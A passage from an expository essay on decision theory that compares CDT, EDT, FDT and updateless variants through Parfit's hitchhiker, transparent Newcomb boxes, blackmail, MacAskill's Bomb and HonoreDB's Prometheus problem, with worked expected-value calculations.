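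Fishing in a shared lake is a typical case. Suppose two people fish for x and y hours, and each hour is worth 12 − x − y to the person fishing, because fish become scarcer as total fishing increases. In the Nash equilibrium, each fishes for 4 hours and gets 4 × 4 = 16. If both must fish for the same number of hours, each gets x(12 − 2x), which is greatest at 3 hours, with a payoff of 18. But a person who knows the other will fish for 3 hours can get 20.25 by fishing for 4.5, which leaves the other with 13.5.

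When players differ in skill or needs, it makes little sense to ask them all to do the same thing. In Roemer's version for such cases, the test is whether any player would prefer everyone to raise or lower their effort by the same proportion. If nobody would, the pattern of effort is an equilibrium. Players don't have to choose a maxim, since the only alternatives are larger and smaller multiples of what people already do. Roemer holds that people reason this way when they see themselves as facing a common problem and trust enough of the others to do likewise. He does not claim that one person's choice determines another's.

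Paul Studtmann and Shyam Gouri Suresh, in *Universalizing and the We* (2021), let the players choose whether to reason in this way. In their model, a player who adopts the Kantian comparison in a Prisoner's Dilemma receives a psychological payoff equal to the payoff for mutual cooperation, whatever the other player does. With the payoffs from the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, she would feel as if she had received $5 even if her opponent defected and left her with nothing. She therefore needs no link between the two players' decisions to cooperate, but she can still lose money to someone who reasons differently.

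## The desert driver and the transparent boxes

When Molly decides whether to vote, she doesn't know how the count will go. Under policy-level choice, an agent should sometimes take the worse of two outcomes even when she can see exactly what each act would bring her, because a plan to do so would have served her better before she saw them. She may therefore still need a decision theory, even though she could simply take the better outcome.

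### Parfit's hitchhiker

The simplest example is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A woman is dying in the desert when a driver stops and offers her a lift to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and hand it over. The driver cannot make her pay once they arrive, but can tell with 99 per cent accuracy whether someone is lying. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. She cares only about herself and will never meet the driver again.

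Suppose she has reached the city. Under CDT, she should keep the money, because paying would cause nothing she wants. Under EDT, she should also keep it, because she already knows she is safe and paying would be evidence only that she is $1,000 poorer.

But she could have worked this out in the desert, and then she could not honestly have promised to pay. If she is going to refuse, the driver leaves her behind 99 times in 100, and her expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she is going to pay, the driver wrongly leaves her behind 1 time in 100, and her expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. Under FDT, she should pay, because the driver's judgement depends on what her decision procedure returns when she is at the cash machine.

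### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, replaces the rescue with money. Box A contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already put the million in box B if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Under EDT, the agent should take only box B, because the expected payoff is $990,000, compared with $11,000 for taking both. Under CDT, the agent should take both, because the contents are already fixed and box A adds $1,000 either way.

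In this version, both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if she predicts that the agent would take only box B on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees the million in box B, so taking both boxes will give her $1,001,000 and taking only box B will give her $1,000,000. EDT now recommends taking both, as CDT does, because the agent's choice no longer gives her any evidence about what box B contains.

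The predictor's rule has to depend on what the agent would do on seeing a full box. If the predictor filled box B whenever she expected the agent to take it alone, an agent could plan to take only box B if it was empty and both boxes if it was full, and every prediction would be wrong. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) avoids such contradictions by letting predictions depend on the agent's policy instead of the act the agent performs.

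With two possible observations and two acts, the agent has four policies:

| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take only B | Take only B | 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 |
| Take only B | Take both | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010 |
| Take both | Take both | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 |
| Take both | Take only B | 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $10,010 |

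The best policy is to take only box B when it is full and to take the $1,000 in box A when box B is empty. Almost all of the difference between policies comes from the choice made when box B is full. Someone who always takes only box B averages $990,000, and someone who always takes both boxes averages $11,000. Yet anyone looking at a full box B gains $1,000 by taking both.

This is the hitchhiker's problem with $1,001,000 added to every payoff. Keeping the money in the city matches taking two full boxes, paying the driver matches leaving box A behind, and dying in the desert matches finding box B empty and taking the $1,000. The better policy beats the other by $979,010 in both problems. Still, many people think that the hitchhiker should pay and that the agent with the boxes should take both.

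Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people's intuitions about the two problems differ because of the framing. The most vivid detail is the abandoned $1,000 in the problem with the boxes and death in the desert in the hitchhiker's story, where refusing to pay also means betraying someone who saved her life. They conclude that such intuitions deserve little trust. But gratitude and honesty are real reasons to pay a rescuer, and they have no counterpart in the problem with the boxes. If these reasons explain why paying seems right, the intuition about the hitchhiker gives little support to any decision theory for selfish agents.

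An FDT agent who leaves the $1,000 behind believes what she sees. She uses it to identify which output of her decision function to vary, the one for "both boxes are full". If the function returned "take only B" in that case, the predictor would probably have filled the box and she would expect $990,010. If it returned "take both", the box would probably have been empty and she would expect $11,000. So when she imagines taking both boxes, she mostly imagines a situation in which she never sees the million.

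### A policy for one agent

Using MacDermott and colleagues' classification, we can separate taking one transparent box from following a rule because it would be good if everyone did, though the two may look alike. They draw each problem as a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and "mechanise" it by adding, for each variable, another variable that represents the mechanism behind it. The mechanism behind the agent's decision is her policy. In the box problem, one arrow runs from her policy to the prediction, since the predictor has studied how she decides.

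They then classify each theory as evidential, causal or functional, and as either updateless or "updateful". An updateful agent varies only her act and takes what she has observed as given. This produces six theories:

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, B full | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
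| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

MacDermott and colleagues constructed a new theory, "updateful FDT", to complete the classification. It differs from the act version of FDT, which supports taking one box because it does not hold the contents of box B fixed.

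When the boxes are transparent, whether a theory recommends taking one box depends entirely on whether it is updateless. Even updateless CDT recommends it, because the agent's policy was a physical feature of her when the predictor studied her, and so is an ordinary cause of what is in the box. This doesn't require another copy of her procedure or anyone else who follows her policy. Even if she were the only person who ever faced the boxes, her policy of taking one box would be worth $979,010 more to her than always taking both.

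The same updateless CDT agent defects against her twin, because physically changing her own policy would not change her twin's, even if both began from the same source code. An agent who follows updateful FDT cooperates with her twin, because she treats both decisions as the output of one procedure, but she takes both transparent boxes. Choosing at the policy level and choosing a rule for everyone who reasons alike therefore don't require each other.

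A universalizer could also ask what would happen if everyone who saw two full boxes took only one. She would get the right policy, but asking about everyone would add nothing, because each person's prize depends only on her own policy. In Molly's election, by contrast, one supporter's vote achieves nothing without the others.

### The case for dropping the update

The main argument for updateless choice starts from precommitment. If CDT or EDT agents knew they would face the transparent boxes, they would pay to bind themselves in advance to leaving box A when box B was full. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent who acts as she would have bound herself to act gets the same results without the binding. Even if she has never thought about such boxes before, she may realize on seeing the million that she would have wanted to commit herself. If she then leaves box A, an accurate predictor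 will probably have foreseen it.

She leaves the $1,000 in box A only if she both ranks whole policies and stops treating the full box as given. If she ranks policies but still treats the full box as given, every policy that leaves box A looks $1,000 worse than one that takes it. If she stops treating the full box as given but varies only her physical act, she still takes the $1,000, because her act has no influence on the prediction.

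Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a rational agent should never expect free information to make her worse off. But an EDT agent would pay to wear a blindfold in front of the transparent boxes. If she couldn't see the contents, she would take only box B, and a predictor who foresaw this would fill it. An updateless agent doesn't need a blindfold, because even after seeing the contents she acts on the plan she would have made beforehand.

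Ranking policies also protects an EDT agent from a trick called XOR blackmail. She hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter only if the house is sound and she will respond by paying $1,000, or if it has termites and she will not pay. Once she has the letter, paying would be strong evidence that her house is sound, so under ordinary EDT she should pay.

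Let t be the probability of termites before any letter arrives. A plan to pay costs her t × $1,000,000 + (1 − t) × $1,000, because under that plan a letter arrives whenever the house is sound. A plan to refuse costs her t × $1,000,000. The plan to pay is worse by (1 − t) × $1,000, so an updateless EDT agent will refuse. She should also refuse under ordinary CDT, because paying has no effect on whether the house has termites.

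These arguments show that an agent has good reason to want an updateless policy beforehand, but they do not yet show that she has a reason to carry it out once she can see the million. A causal decision theorist may accept that her earlier policy caused the box to be full and add that she can no longer change that policy.

### The argument from success

Yudkowsky and Soares think that the other arguments get their force from a more basic one, which is that agents who follow FDT end up with more of what they want. The argument needs four premises:

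1. The purpose of rational choice is to get what one values, so a theory whose followers reliably get more is, other things being equal, a better theory.
2. Agents who would leave the $1,000 average $990,010, and agents who would take both boxes average $11,000.
3. The problem is fair, so the difference reflects how well the agents choose and not a prejudice against one way of choosing.
4. In every fair problem, followers of FDT do at least as well as followers of CDT and EDT.

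The conclusion is that FDT is the better theory of rational choice, and that leaving $1,000 in plain view is therefore rational.

The averages are correct, but they may not be the right thing to compare. Imagine 100 people who would take one full box and 100 who would take two. On average, 99 people in the one-box group and one in the two-box group see a full box. The one-boxers do far better as a group, but among the 100 people who see the million, the richest is the lone two-boxer, who leaves with $1,001,000. In the comments on *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better on a population average, but denies that this is the right test. Schwarz prefers to compare how well the theories do in a wide range of decision problems, however the agents came to face them, and by that test CDT generally does better.

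Fairness is also hard to define. Any theory will fail if someone decides to punish its followers. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a predictor who rewards people for picking whichever act comes first in the alphabet *because* it comes first, but those rewards would be no argument for choosing alphabetically. They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem, including what she would have done if she had seen something else. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard, since the predictor does not care why someone takes one box.

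Schwarz later described a problem called Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon puts a million in an opaque box only for people who *would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem*. One-boxers do worse here. Yudkowsky and Soares's definition excludes this case because the payoff depends on behaviour in a different problem. But an agent who doesn't know which problems it will face could meet either one, and Schwarz sees no reason to think the revenge version is more far-fetched than the original.

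Yudkowsky and Soares point out a flaw in the definition of a fair problem. Suppose someone owns a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who does the same thing as the copy. The outcome depends only on what people do, yet the FDT agent always loses and a CDT agent may win. It seems fairer to compare the FDT agent with a CDT agent who is punished for doing the same thing as a copy of a CDT agent. Yudkowsky and Soares do not know how to make such substitutions in general, and report only that they have found no intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses.

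Rival theorists can also interpret "depends" in ways that favor their own theories. A causal decision theorist may object that the outcome of Newcomb's problem depends on both the agent's choice and the contents of box B, which the agent can't control. A defender of EDT may count evidential dependence. Schwarz concludes that the reading on which FDT wins is "tailored to FDT", and supports this with a case about a man whose father followed the same theory.

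FDT's recommendation also depends on how the predictor works. William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. She runs nothing like the agent's decision procedure, so under FDT the agent should apparently take both boxes. MacAskill thinks this removes much of the theory's appeal, since people who favour one box do not usually ask how the predictor makes her predictions. However, the argument from success supports taking both boxes here, because a Scot who does so gets the same prediction as any other Scot and leaves with $1,000 more.

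### Blackmail and the bomb

Even if FDT agents do better on average, the theory's advice in particular cases might be so bad that we should reject it anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a blackmailer who has information that would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000 if it became public. She can start a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within a day, and she cannot stop the program once it is running. She therefore starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

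Under CDT and EDT, a victim who receives the threat should pay, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. Predictors can therefore safely blackmail people who follow either theory. Under FDT, the victim should refuse, because a blackmailer who foresaw a refusal would not have started the program. The victim should still refuse if the blackmailer makes mistakes, provided they are rare enough. If she wrongly targets a refuser with probability e, a policy of refusing costs e × $1,000,000 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000, so an FDT agent refuses if e is below 0.1 per cent and pays if it is above.

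Schwarz objects by changing the amounts. Suppose exposure would ruin you and the blackmailer wants a single payment of $1. She is extremely reliable but not infallible, and you are certain nothing like this will ever happen to you again, so refusing would not deter anyone. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. FDT agents are less likely to be in this position, but you are already in it, so "not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

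A commenter replied that an FDT agent would pay if the demand was small enough relative to the blackmailer's error rate. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, she will pay $1 as long as the blackmailer wrongly targets refusers at least once in a million times. This shows that FDT agents don't refuse every threat, but the objection still stands because, as Schwarz answered, the blackmailer can always be reliable enough that an FDT agent would accept ruin to save a dollar.

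The stakes are higher in MacAskill's Bomb case, where you must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated you to predict your choice. If she predicted "right", she put a bomb in the left box, and if she predicted "left", she put nothing in it. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion. She left a note saying she predicted "right", and you can see the bomb. You are the last person in the universe, so no one will predict your behaviour again.

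Under CDT and EDT, you should pay the $100, but under FDT you should take the left box and burn. If your policy is to take the left box, you almost never find a bomb in it and almost always save $100, so the policy is better unless you value your life at more than $100 trillion trillion. MacAskill thinks FDT's recommendation violates Guaranteed Payoffs, the basic requirement that an agent who is certain what each act will bring her should choose the one that brings her the most.

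In *Defending Functional Decision Theory*, a 2022 LessWrong post, Heighn accepts FDT's verdict that the agent in Bomb should take the left box. Heighn compares the objection that there is a bomb in the box to the objection that the hitchhiker is already in the city. The parallel holds because the same reasoning leads an FDT agent to pay the driver and to take the left box. But a reader who finds the verdict on Bomb incredible may, by the same parallel, start to doubt that a selfish hitchhiker should pay.

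The cases differ in who benefits. The hitchhiker who pays $1,000 in the city is alive because of her policy. The agent who sees the bomb and the victim who refuses to pay a dollar are the rare people for whom the policy has failed. It helps luckier versions of them, who may never exist. This difference helps explain why people agree much more easily about the hitchhiker, although neither CDT nor FDT treats it as relevant.

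Abram Demski, who commented on MacAskill's draft, compares the agent in Bomb to a gambler who has lost a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one and now complains that the bet was irrational. Demski holds that an updateless agent "gets the most utility" in the sense that her policy has the highest expected value under the probabilities that define the problem. Those probabilities should count because the description of Bomb includes the predictor's error rate. MacAskill answers that prior probabilities are a poor standard, since someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but has learned that she prefers hummus should choose hummus. Demski replies that the best policy already takes such evidence into account.

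Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, noticed that the story does not specify what the simulation sees. If it sees an empty left box, it will take that box, so an agent who sees a bomb must be facing the predictor's rare mistake. Her response to the bomb then has no effect on the prediction, so even an updateless agent should pay the $100. If the simulation also sees a bomb, she cannot tell whether she is real or simulated. A selfish agent might reason that if she is the simulation, she will vanish whatever she does, and if she is real, the left box will kill her, so she should take the right one.

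Dai admits that an updateless agent cannot reason this way. The agent's utility function ranks whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me", so she has to care about her copies as well as herself. Dai thinks people plausibly do have selfish values, which such a function cannot represent. For them, the difficulty with Bomb may come from the limits updateless theory puts on an agent's values as well as from its rule for choosing.

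### Which act, or which agent?

MacAskill thinks the two sides are partly answering different questions. One can evaluate an act, a disposition, a character or a decision procedure. FDT seems to him to evaluate acts only indirectly, as Hooker's rule consequentialism does, whereas CDT and EDT evaluate them directly.

MacAskill instead applies CDT separately to each thing being evaluated, such as a disposition or an act. For someone who may be stranded in the desert, the best disposition is to pay her rescuers, but once she is in the city, the best act is to keep the money. These verdicts are consistent because one is about a disposition and the other is about an act. Similarly, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) limits decision theory to which decisions are sensible and leaves desirable dispositions to some other subject. A commenter complained that this was a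 way to "define your way to victory".

Schwarz also separates the two questions. An engineer who wants an agent that does well over its lifetime might avoid CDT with purely selfish values, but she need not use FDT. She could build a CDT agent vengeful enough to prefer ruin to giving in to a blackmailer, or one that cares about other people and therefore cooperates with its twin. Heighn objects that this only changes the problem, as if the programmer of a bad chess program redefined the opening position as a win instead of improving the program's play. The objection is fair if the agent's values are fixed, but the engineer in Schwarz's example is free to choose them.

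Both sides agree that the traveler is better off being the sort of person who pays the driver, that she should bind herself to pay if she can, and that paying in the city causes her only a loss. The remaining disagreement is about whether the act of paying is itself rational. This matters in practice for a traveler who reaches the city without having formed a disposition or made a plan. On MacAskill's view she has no selfish reason to pay, whereas FDT gives her one because the driver's prediction depended on the decision she is making now.

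The argument from success shows which policy is worth having, but it does not settle whether leaving the $1,000 is rational. That conclusion also requires the premise that the right act is whichever one the best policy assigns, which anyone who accepts Guaranteed Payoffs rejects. Demski replies that CDT and EDT agents choosing a procedure for later problems would often pick FDT over their own theories, so it is odd to say that those theories are right about the later acts. Some causal decision theorists accept this oddity.

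### The updateless agent as a deontologist

A designer has a clear reason to build an agent that follows an updateless policy, but the agent's own reason for following it is harder to see when she is certain to lose by it. Suppose a trustworthy predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid her $100 on tails. If it lands tails, the predictor asks for the $100. Before the toss, a plan to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. If the coin then lands tails, the updateless agent pays the $100, knowing that she will get nothing for it.

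On one interpretation, she cares about every possible history in proportion to the probability she gave it at the start. She is glad to pay because of the $10,000 in the history where the coin landed heads, even though she knows this history is not the real one.

On another interpretation, she cares only about whether her act in the actual world is the one that a fixed formula picks out. This makes her a deontologist, someone who thinks that an act can be right whatever its results. She pays because the formula makes paying the right act. The formula still contains probabilities, but they only help define the right act and no longer express her beliefs about the coin.

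The rule is chosen on consequentialist grounds. A designer who would receive the agent's winnings, and who did not yet know how the coin would land, would choose it for the $4,950. The designer decides which agent to build, and the agent then considers only what her rule requires. This resembles rule consequentialism, except that the rule governs a single agent and may serve entirely selfish ends.

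This interpretation creates a problem for the argument from success. If the agent values only doing the right thing, she gives up money but no utility when she pays the $100, and she would give up no utility by taking the left box in Bomb. But then the averages of $990,010 and $11,000 measure what her designer values, so they no longer show that she gets more of what she values herself.

The interpretation also doesn't justify her rule, because an agent who always took the first option on any list could equally be a deontologist about doing so and be just as satisfied with the results.

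## A creator who makes only those predicted to take one box

The agent who sees two full transparent boxes exists whatever her policy, which affects only how much money she finds. In HonoreDB's *You're in Newcomb's Box* (2011), a post on LessWrong, the prediction determines whether the chooser exists. A trustworthy being called Omega shows her two boxes, A and B, each containing $100. She may take both or only box B, and keeps what she takes.

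Before she chooses, Omega tells her where she came from. A god called Prometheus had a large set of blueprints for human embryos. For each one, he predicted whether the embryo would grow into someone who would take only box B in this situation or someone who would take both boxes. If he predicted only box B, he created the embryo and implanted it in a woman; otherwise, he filed the blueprint away. His predictions were very good but not perfect.

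Both boxes are full whatever Prometheus predicted, so taking both always yields $100 more than leaving box A. The only possible reason to leave it is that Prometheus rarely creates people who would take it.

### Two policies and the value of existing

Let *a* be the probability that Prometheus predicts correctly. Let V be the value of existing, in dollars and apart from the money in the boxes, with never existing set at 0. Someone whose policy is to take one box comes to exist with probability *a* and then has V + 100. Someone whose policy is to take both comes to exist with probability 1 − *a* and then has V + 200. Taking one box is the better policy if

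a(V + 100) > (1 − a)(V + 200)

When *a* is above 1/2, this is the same as V > (200 − 300a)/(2a − 1). At a = 0.6, V must exceed 100. If V is 1,000, taking one box is worth 0.6 × 1,100 = 660 and taking both is worth 0.4 × 1,200 = 480. At a = 0.51, V must exceed 2,350. At a = 0.9, the threshold is −87.5, so any non-negative V is enough. Even at V = 0, taking one box is worth 90 and taking both is worth 20, because only a person who exists can collect the money.

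Someone who conditions on existing drops the probabilities and compares V + 100 with V + 200. V cancels out, so she takes both boxes for the extra 100. She does this no matter how much she values her life, so the disagreement is not about that value.

A policy can also involve chance. Suppose the chooser takes one box with probability p, and Prometheus can foresee p but not how her coin will land. The probability that he creates her then rises linearly from 1 − *a* at p = 0 to *a* at p = 1. At *a* = 0.6, her expected value is (0.4 + 0.2p)(V + 200 − 100p), which for V between 0 and 200 is greatest at p = V/200. If V is 100, always taking one box and never doing so are each worth 120, but deciding by a fair coin toss is worth 125. Always taking one box is the best policy only if V is at least 200 when *a* = 0.6, or at least 12.5 when *a* = 0.9.

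### What each theory recommends

| Method | Verdict | Assumption behind the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Both boxes | Her act comes too late to affect her creation |
| EDT | Both boxes | She already knows that she exists |
| Updateful FDT | Both boxes | Her existence stays fixed when she varies her function's output |
| FDT | One box, if V is above the threshold | The prediction depends on her decision function, and her existence does not stay fixed |
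| Updateless EDT | One box, if V is above the threshold | The probabilities that count are those from before her creation |
| Updateless CDT | One box only if her policy was already in the blueprint | Her policy must be a cause of the prediction |
| Universalizing | Depends on who "everyone" is | See below |

Under EDT, she has no reason to leave $100 behind. Taking both boxes would be strong evidence that Prometheus misjudged her, but his mistake doesn't make her worse off.

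FDT's recommendation depends on how Prometheus uses a blueprint to make his prediction. If he works out how the grown person would reason, his prediction depends on her decision function. If he has only noticed that embryos with a certain gene tend to become one-boxers, his prediction is merely correlated with her choice, as taking vitamins is with having healthy kidneys, and an FDT agent will take both boxes. Several commenters on HonoreDB's post drew this distinction.

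Updateless CDT gives no clear answer, because the prediction comes before the chooser's birth. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) discusses a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor relies on the agent's genes. If the agent imagines committing herself at any time after her birth, the commitment has no causal effect on the prediction, so CDT still recommends two boxes. It recommends one box only if she imagines altering, before her birth, the genes that will shape her choice.

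A universalizer has to decide whether "everyone" includes people who never come to exist. If she counts only the people who face the boxes, a rule of taking both boxes gives each of them $200 instead of $100. If she counts everyone whose blueprint Prometheus considers, she must also take into account which of them would live under each rule, and her comparison becomes the same as the updateless agent's.

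### Comparing a life with never existing

The calculation compares the value of never existing with the value of a life, and many people doubt that this makes sense. A person who never exists is not badly off, because there is no such person. One commenter called an offer to people who don't exist "a sucker's bait", arguing that rewards and punishments can affect only people who do.

The chooser can avoid this difficulty by treating V as a preference between histories of the world. She exists now, and she may prefer a history that contains her to one that does not, just as she may have preferences about what happens after her death. She can have this preference even if her absence would not be bad for anyone. HonoreDB seems to have this kind of preference in mind when distinguishing a wish not to stop existing from a wish to have existed at all, and reports scoring the universe "higher for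 having me in it".

But V is then no longer self-interest in the ordinary sense. A hitchhiker who dies in the desert loses her life, but nobody loses anything when Prometheus files a blueprint away. This weakens the argument from success, which is that followers of FDT end up with more of what they want. The two-boxers whom Prometheus rejected never existed, so they didn't end up with less of what they wanted, and the few he created by mistake have $100 more than anyone else he created.

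The zero point also matters in the Prometheus case, because adding 100 to the utility of every outcome in which the chooser exists can change which policy is better. At a = 0.6, for example, raising V from 50 to 150 changes the better pure policy from two boxes to one. In an ordinary decision, adding the same amount to every possible outcome never changes which act is best. Someone who thinks that a life and non-existence cannot be compared therefore can't express her view by setting V at 0, since that is itself a comparison and favours one box at a = 0.9. She has to leave the histories in which she doesn't exist out of the calculation, and then she will take both boxes.

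### Existence as evidence

The most common reply to HonoreDB was that the chooser knows she exists. In every history where someone makes the choice, that person already exists. The commenter Aris Katsaris argued that what matters is how likely this particular person is to take both boxes, not how likely Prometheus was to create a two-boxer.

Defenders of one-boxing answered that the same reasoning would lead an agent to take both transparent boxes, since she can see the million. The parallel is close, but an agent facing the transparent boxes might have found box B empty, and her policy includes an act for that case. In the Prometheus case, a policy has no second observation to cover, because nobody observes her own non-existence.

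Another commenter tried to apply this difference within updateless decision theory, suggesting that only copies of the chooser who face the decision should count. Each of them does better with $200, and those who were never created get nothing either way. But this argument takes the number of created people as given, when the policy helps determine it. Suppose Prometheus considers 1,000 blueprints at a = 0.9. If they all share a policy of taking one box, 900 people will live and have $100 each, compared with 100 people who have $200 each if the shared policy is to take both. The commenter later acknowledged that the argument might misread the theory. An updateless agent needs Prometheus's prediction to depend on what she would do, which can be true even if nobody experiences the other outcome.

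Conditioning on existence can also lead an agent to choose badly. Suppose a fair coin settled long ago whether a flood will destroy a distant town. A perfectly accurate Prometheus created the chooser in only two cases, if there would be no flood and she would burn a $50 note, or if there would be a flood and she would keep the note. She cares about the town whether or not she lives, and her own life would be equally good in either case. Given that she exists, burning the note would be conclusive evidence that the town is safe, so under EDT she should burn it. But whether her policy is to burn or keep the note, the chance of a flood is 1/2, and so is her chance of existing. The only effect of a policy of burning the note is that she loses $50 if she exists.

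Her existence here plays the same role as the letter in XOR blackmail. An updateless agent will keep the note, as will a CDT agent who takes her existence for granted. The example therefore counts against treating existence as evidence the way EDT does, but it does not show that the chooser should give up $100 to Prometheus.

### Someone else in her place

So far, a rejected blueprint has meant that nobody is born. Prometheus might instead move on to another blueprint, so that someone else lives in the chooser's place. Let w be the value she gives to that person's life, including any money from the boxes. Taking one box is now worth a(V + 100) + (1 − a)w, and taking both is worth (1 − a)(V + 200) + aw. One-boxing is the better policy if

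V − w > (200 − 300a)/(2a − 1)

The threshold is the same as before, but it now applies to how much more she values her own life than her replacement's. At a = 0.6, valuing her own life at 1,000,000 does not meet the threshold if she values her replacement's equally.

Suppose she is impartial between herself and her replacement, and expects the replacement to take one box, so that w = V + 100. A policy of taking one box then yields V + 100 whoever is born. A policy of taking both yields the same when Prometheus predicts correctly and $100 more when he makes a mistake, so it is better by 100(1 − a). She should therefore take both boxes whenever a < 1. If the replacement's life would be just as good as hers, the argument for taking one box depends on her caring that she is the one who lives.

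If nobody takes her place, impartiality doesn't determine which policy to choose, because the two lead to populations of different sizes. As one commenter noted, total utilitarians should take one box and average utilitarians should take both.

### When the demanded act is self-mutilation

Leaving $100 behind is easy, but Katsaris proposed a version with higher stakes. The choice is between a million dollars and horrible self-mutilation, and Prometheus creates only people he expects to mutilate themselves. Katsaris would take the money. If Prometheus is right 99.99 per cent of the time, about 10,000 people will mutilate themselves for each one who does not, but Katsaris cares only about being the one who does not.

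Suppose that V is 10,000,000 and that the mutilation is as bad as losing 9,000,000. A policy of self-mutilation is worth 0.9999 × 1,000,000, or just under 1,000,000. A policy of taking the money is worth 0.0001 × 11,000,000 = 1,100. An updateless agent should therefore maim herself. With these numbers, she should refuse only if the mutilation would be worse than losing about 9,998,900, which is nearly all of V, so she should refuse if it would make her life worse than never existing.

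The policy can be less severe if she is allowed to randomize. Suppose Prometheus creates her with the same probability p with which she would mutilate herself, and cannot predict the outcome of her randomization. The best p is then 0.55, which is worth about 3,000,000. She accepts a lower chance of existing in return for a 45% chance of not mutilating herself if she does exist.

This resembles the Bomb case, except that the agent who burns there is one of the few who are worse off for following their policy. A person who maims herself for Prometheus is a typical beneficiary of her policy, like the hitchhiker who pays, because without it she would almost certainly not have lived. If the verdict on Bomb is so hard to accept because the victim gains nothing from her policy, that objection is weaker here, unless one denies that coming into existence is a benefit.

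The calculation also assumes that Prometheus would make the same demand whatever policies people had. One commenter imagined parents who have a child only because they expect the child to do something terrible, and suggested that refusing might be collectively rational because it would deter such parents. Suppose Prometheus predicts perfectly and, if he predicts that the chooser would refuse, there is a probability q that he drops the demand and creates her anyway. Ignoring the million dollars, refusing is worth qV and complying is worth V minus the harm of the mutilation. With the numbers above, she should refuse if q exceeds 0.1. As in the blackmail case, the best policy depends on how the other party would respond to a refusal.

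### Could the chooser be a simulation?

Everyone in the debate so far has assumed that anyone making the choice has already been born. If Prometheus predicts by simulating people, that assumption may be wrong. Aaronson's *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) calls predicting someone in Newcomb's problem "you-complete", because she could base her choice on anything, even the number of letters in a childhood friend's name. A reliable predictor would therefore need a simulation detailed enough to be another copy of her. The person choosing might be that copy, not yet born, and then her decision would causally affect the prediction.

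In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) works this out for Newcomb's problem. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of. A detailed simulation of the participant would then be conscious and unable to tell that it was a simulation. If she gives probability 1/2 to being the simulation, taking one box gains $1,000,000 for the real participant in that case and loses her $1,000 otherwise. The expected gain is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, so CDT itself recommends taking one box.

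The same reasoning applies to Prometheus. Let s be the chooser's credence that she is his simulation, and suppose the simulation's choice settles whether he creates the person. Let m be the money that the created person will take, either 100 or 200. If the chooser is simulated, taking one box causes a life worth V + m. If she is real, it costs her $100. Under CDT she should take one box if

s(V + m) > 100(1 − s)

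With m = 100, this requires V to exceed 0 at s = 1/2, 800 at s = 0.1 and 9,800 at s = 0.01. She can still update on "I exist", but she no longer infers from it that Prometheus has already created her, because a simulated chooser exists too.

HonoreDB's post does not mention a simulation, so it leaves open how large s is. Neal thinks that moderately good predictions can come from statistical patterns, and that only near-perfect ones require simulated thought. On that view, a chooser has little reason to suspect that she is simulated if she learns that Prometheus is right 60 per cent of the time, but much more if she learns that he is almost never wrong.

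The argument also requires a simulated chooser to care about the created person. Neal notes that a simulation who cared only about herself should decide as if she were real, like the selfish agent in Bomb, so CDT would again recommend taking both boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre because the chooser is never sure that she isn't the real participant, and because someone who cared only about "me" at this moment would also have no reason to care about her future self.

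This reply is less convincing in the Prometheus case. A simulated agent in Newcomb's problem can enrich a participant who exists anyway, but here her choice determines whether there will be a participant at all. She could care a great deal about how any created person fares and still see no reason to create one. The zero point is also less clear, because if the simulation is conscious, a rejected two-boxer did exist for a while, and V measures the value of a further life like hers.

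### When CDT supports the policy that was best beforehand

Cooper and colleagues ask more generally when CDT, combined with reasonable beliefs about who and where the agent is, supports the policy that was best *ex ante*, or beforehand. By this they mean the policy with the highest expected utility when the agent conditions on following it, as EDT would, which takes the predictor's response into account.

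In their model, a decision problem moves through a series of states, ending in a terminal state that has a utility. At each earlier state, a "dependant" acts. A dependant is anything whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy, including the agent herself, a simulation of her or a twin. A dependence function F takes the agent's policy and returns the dependant's policy. For an exact copy, the two policies are the same.

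Self-locating beliefs are the agent's probabilities for being at each non-terminal state. Under a theory called Generalised Thirding, she divides her credence in proportion to how many choosers she expects there to be at each state:

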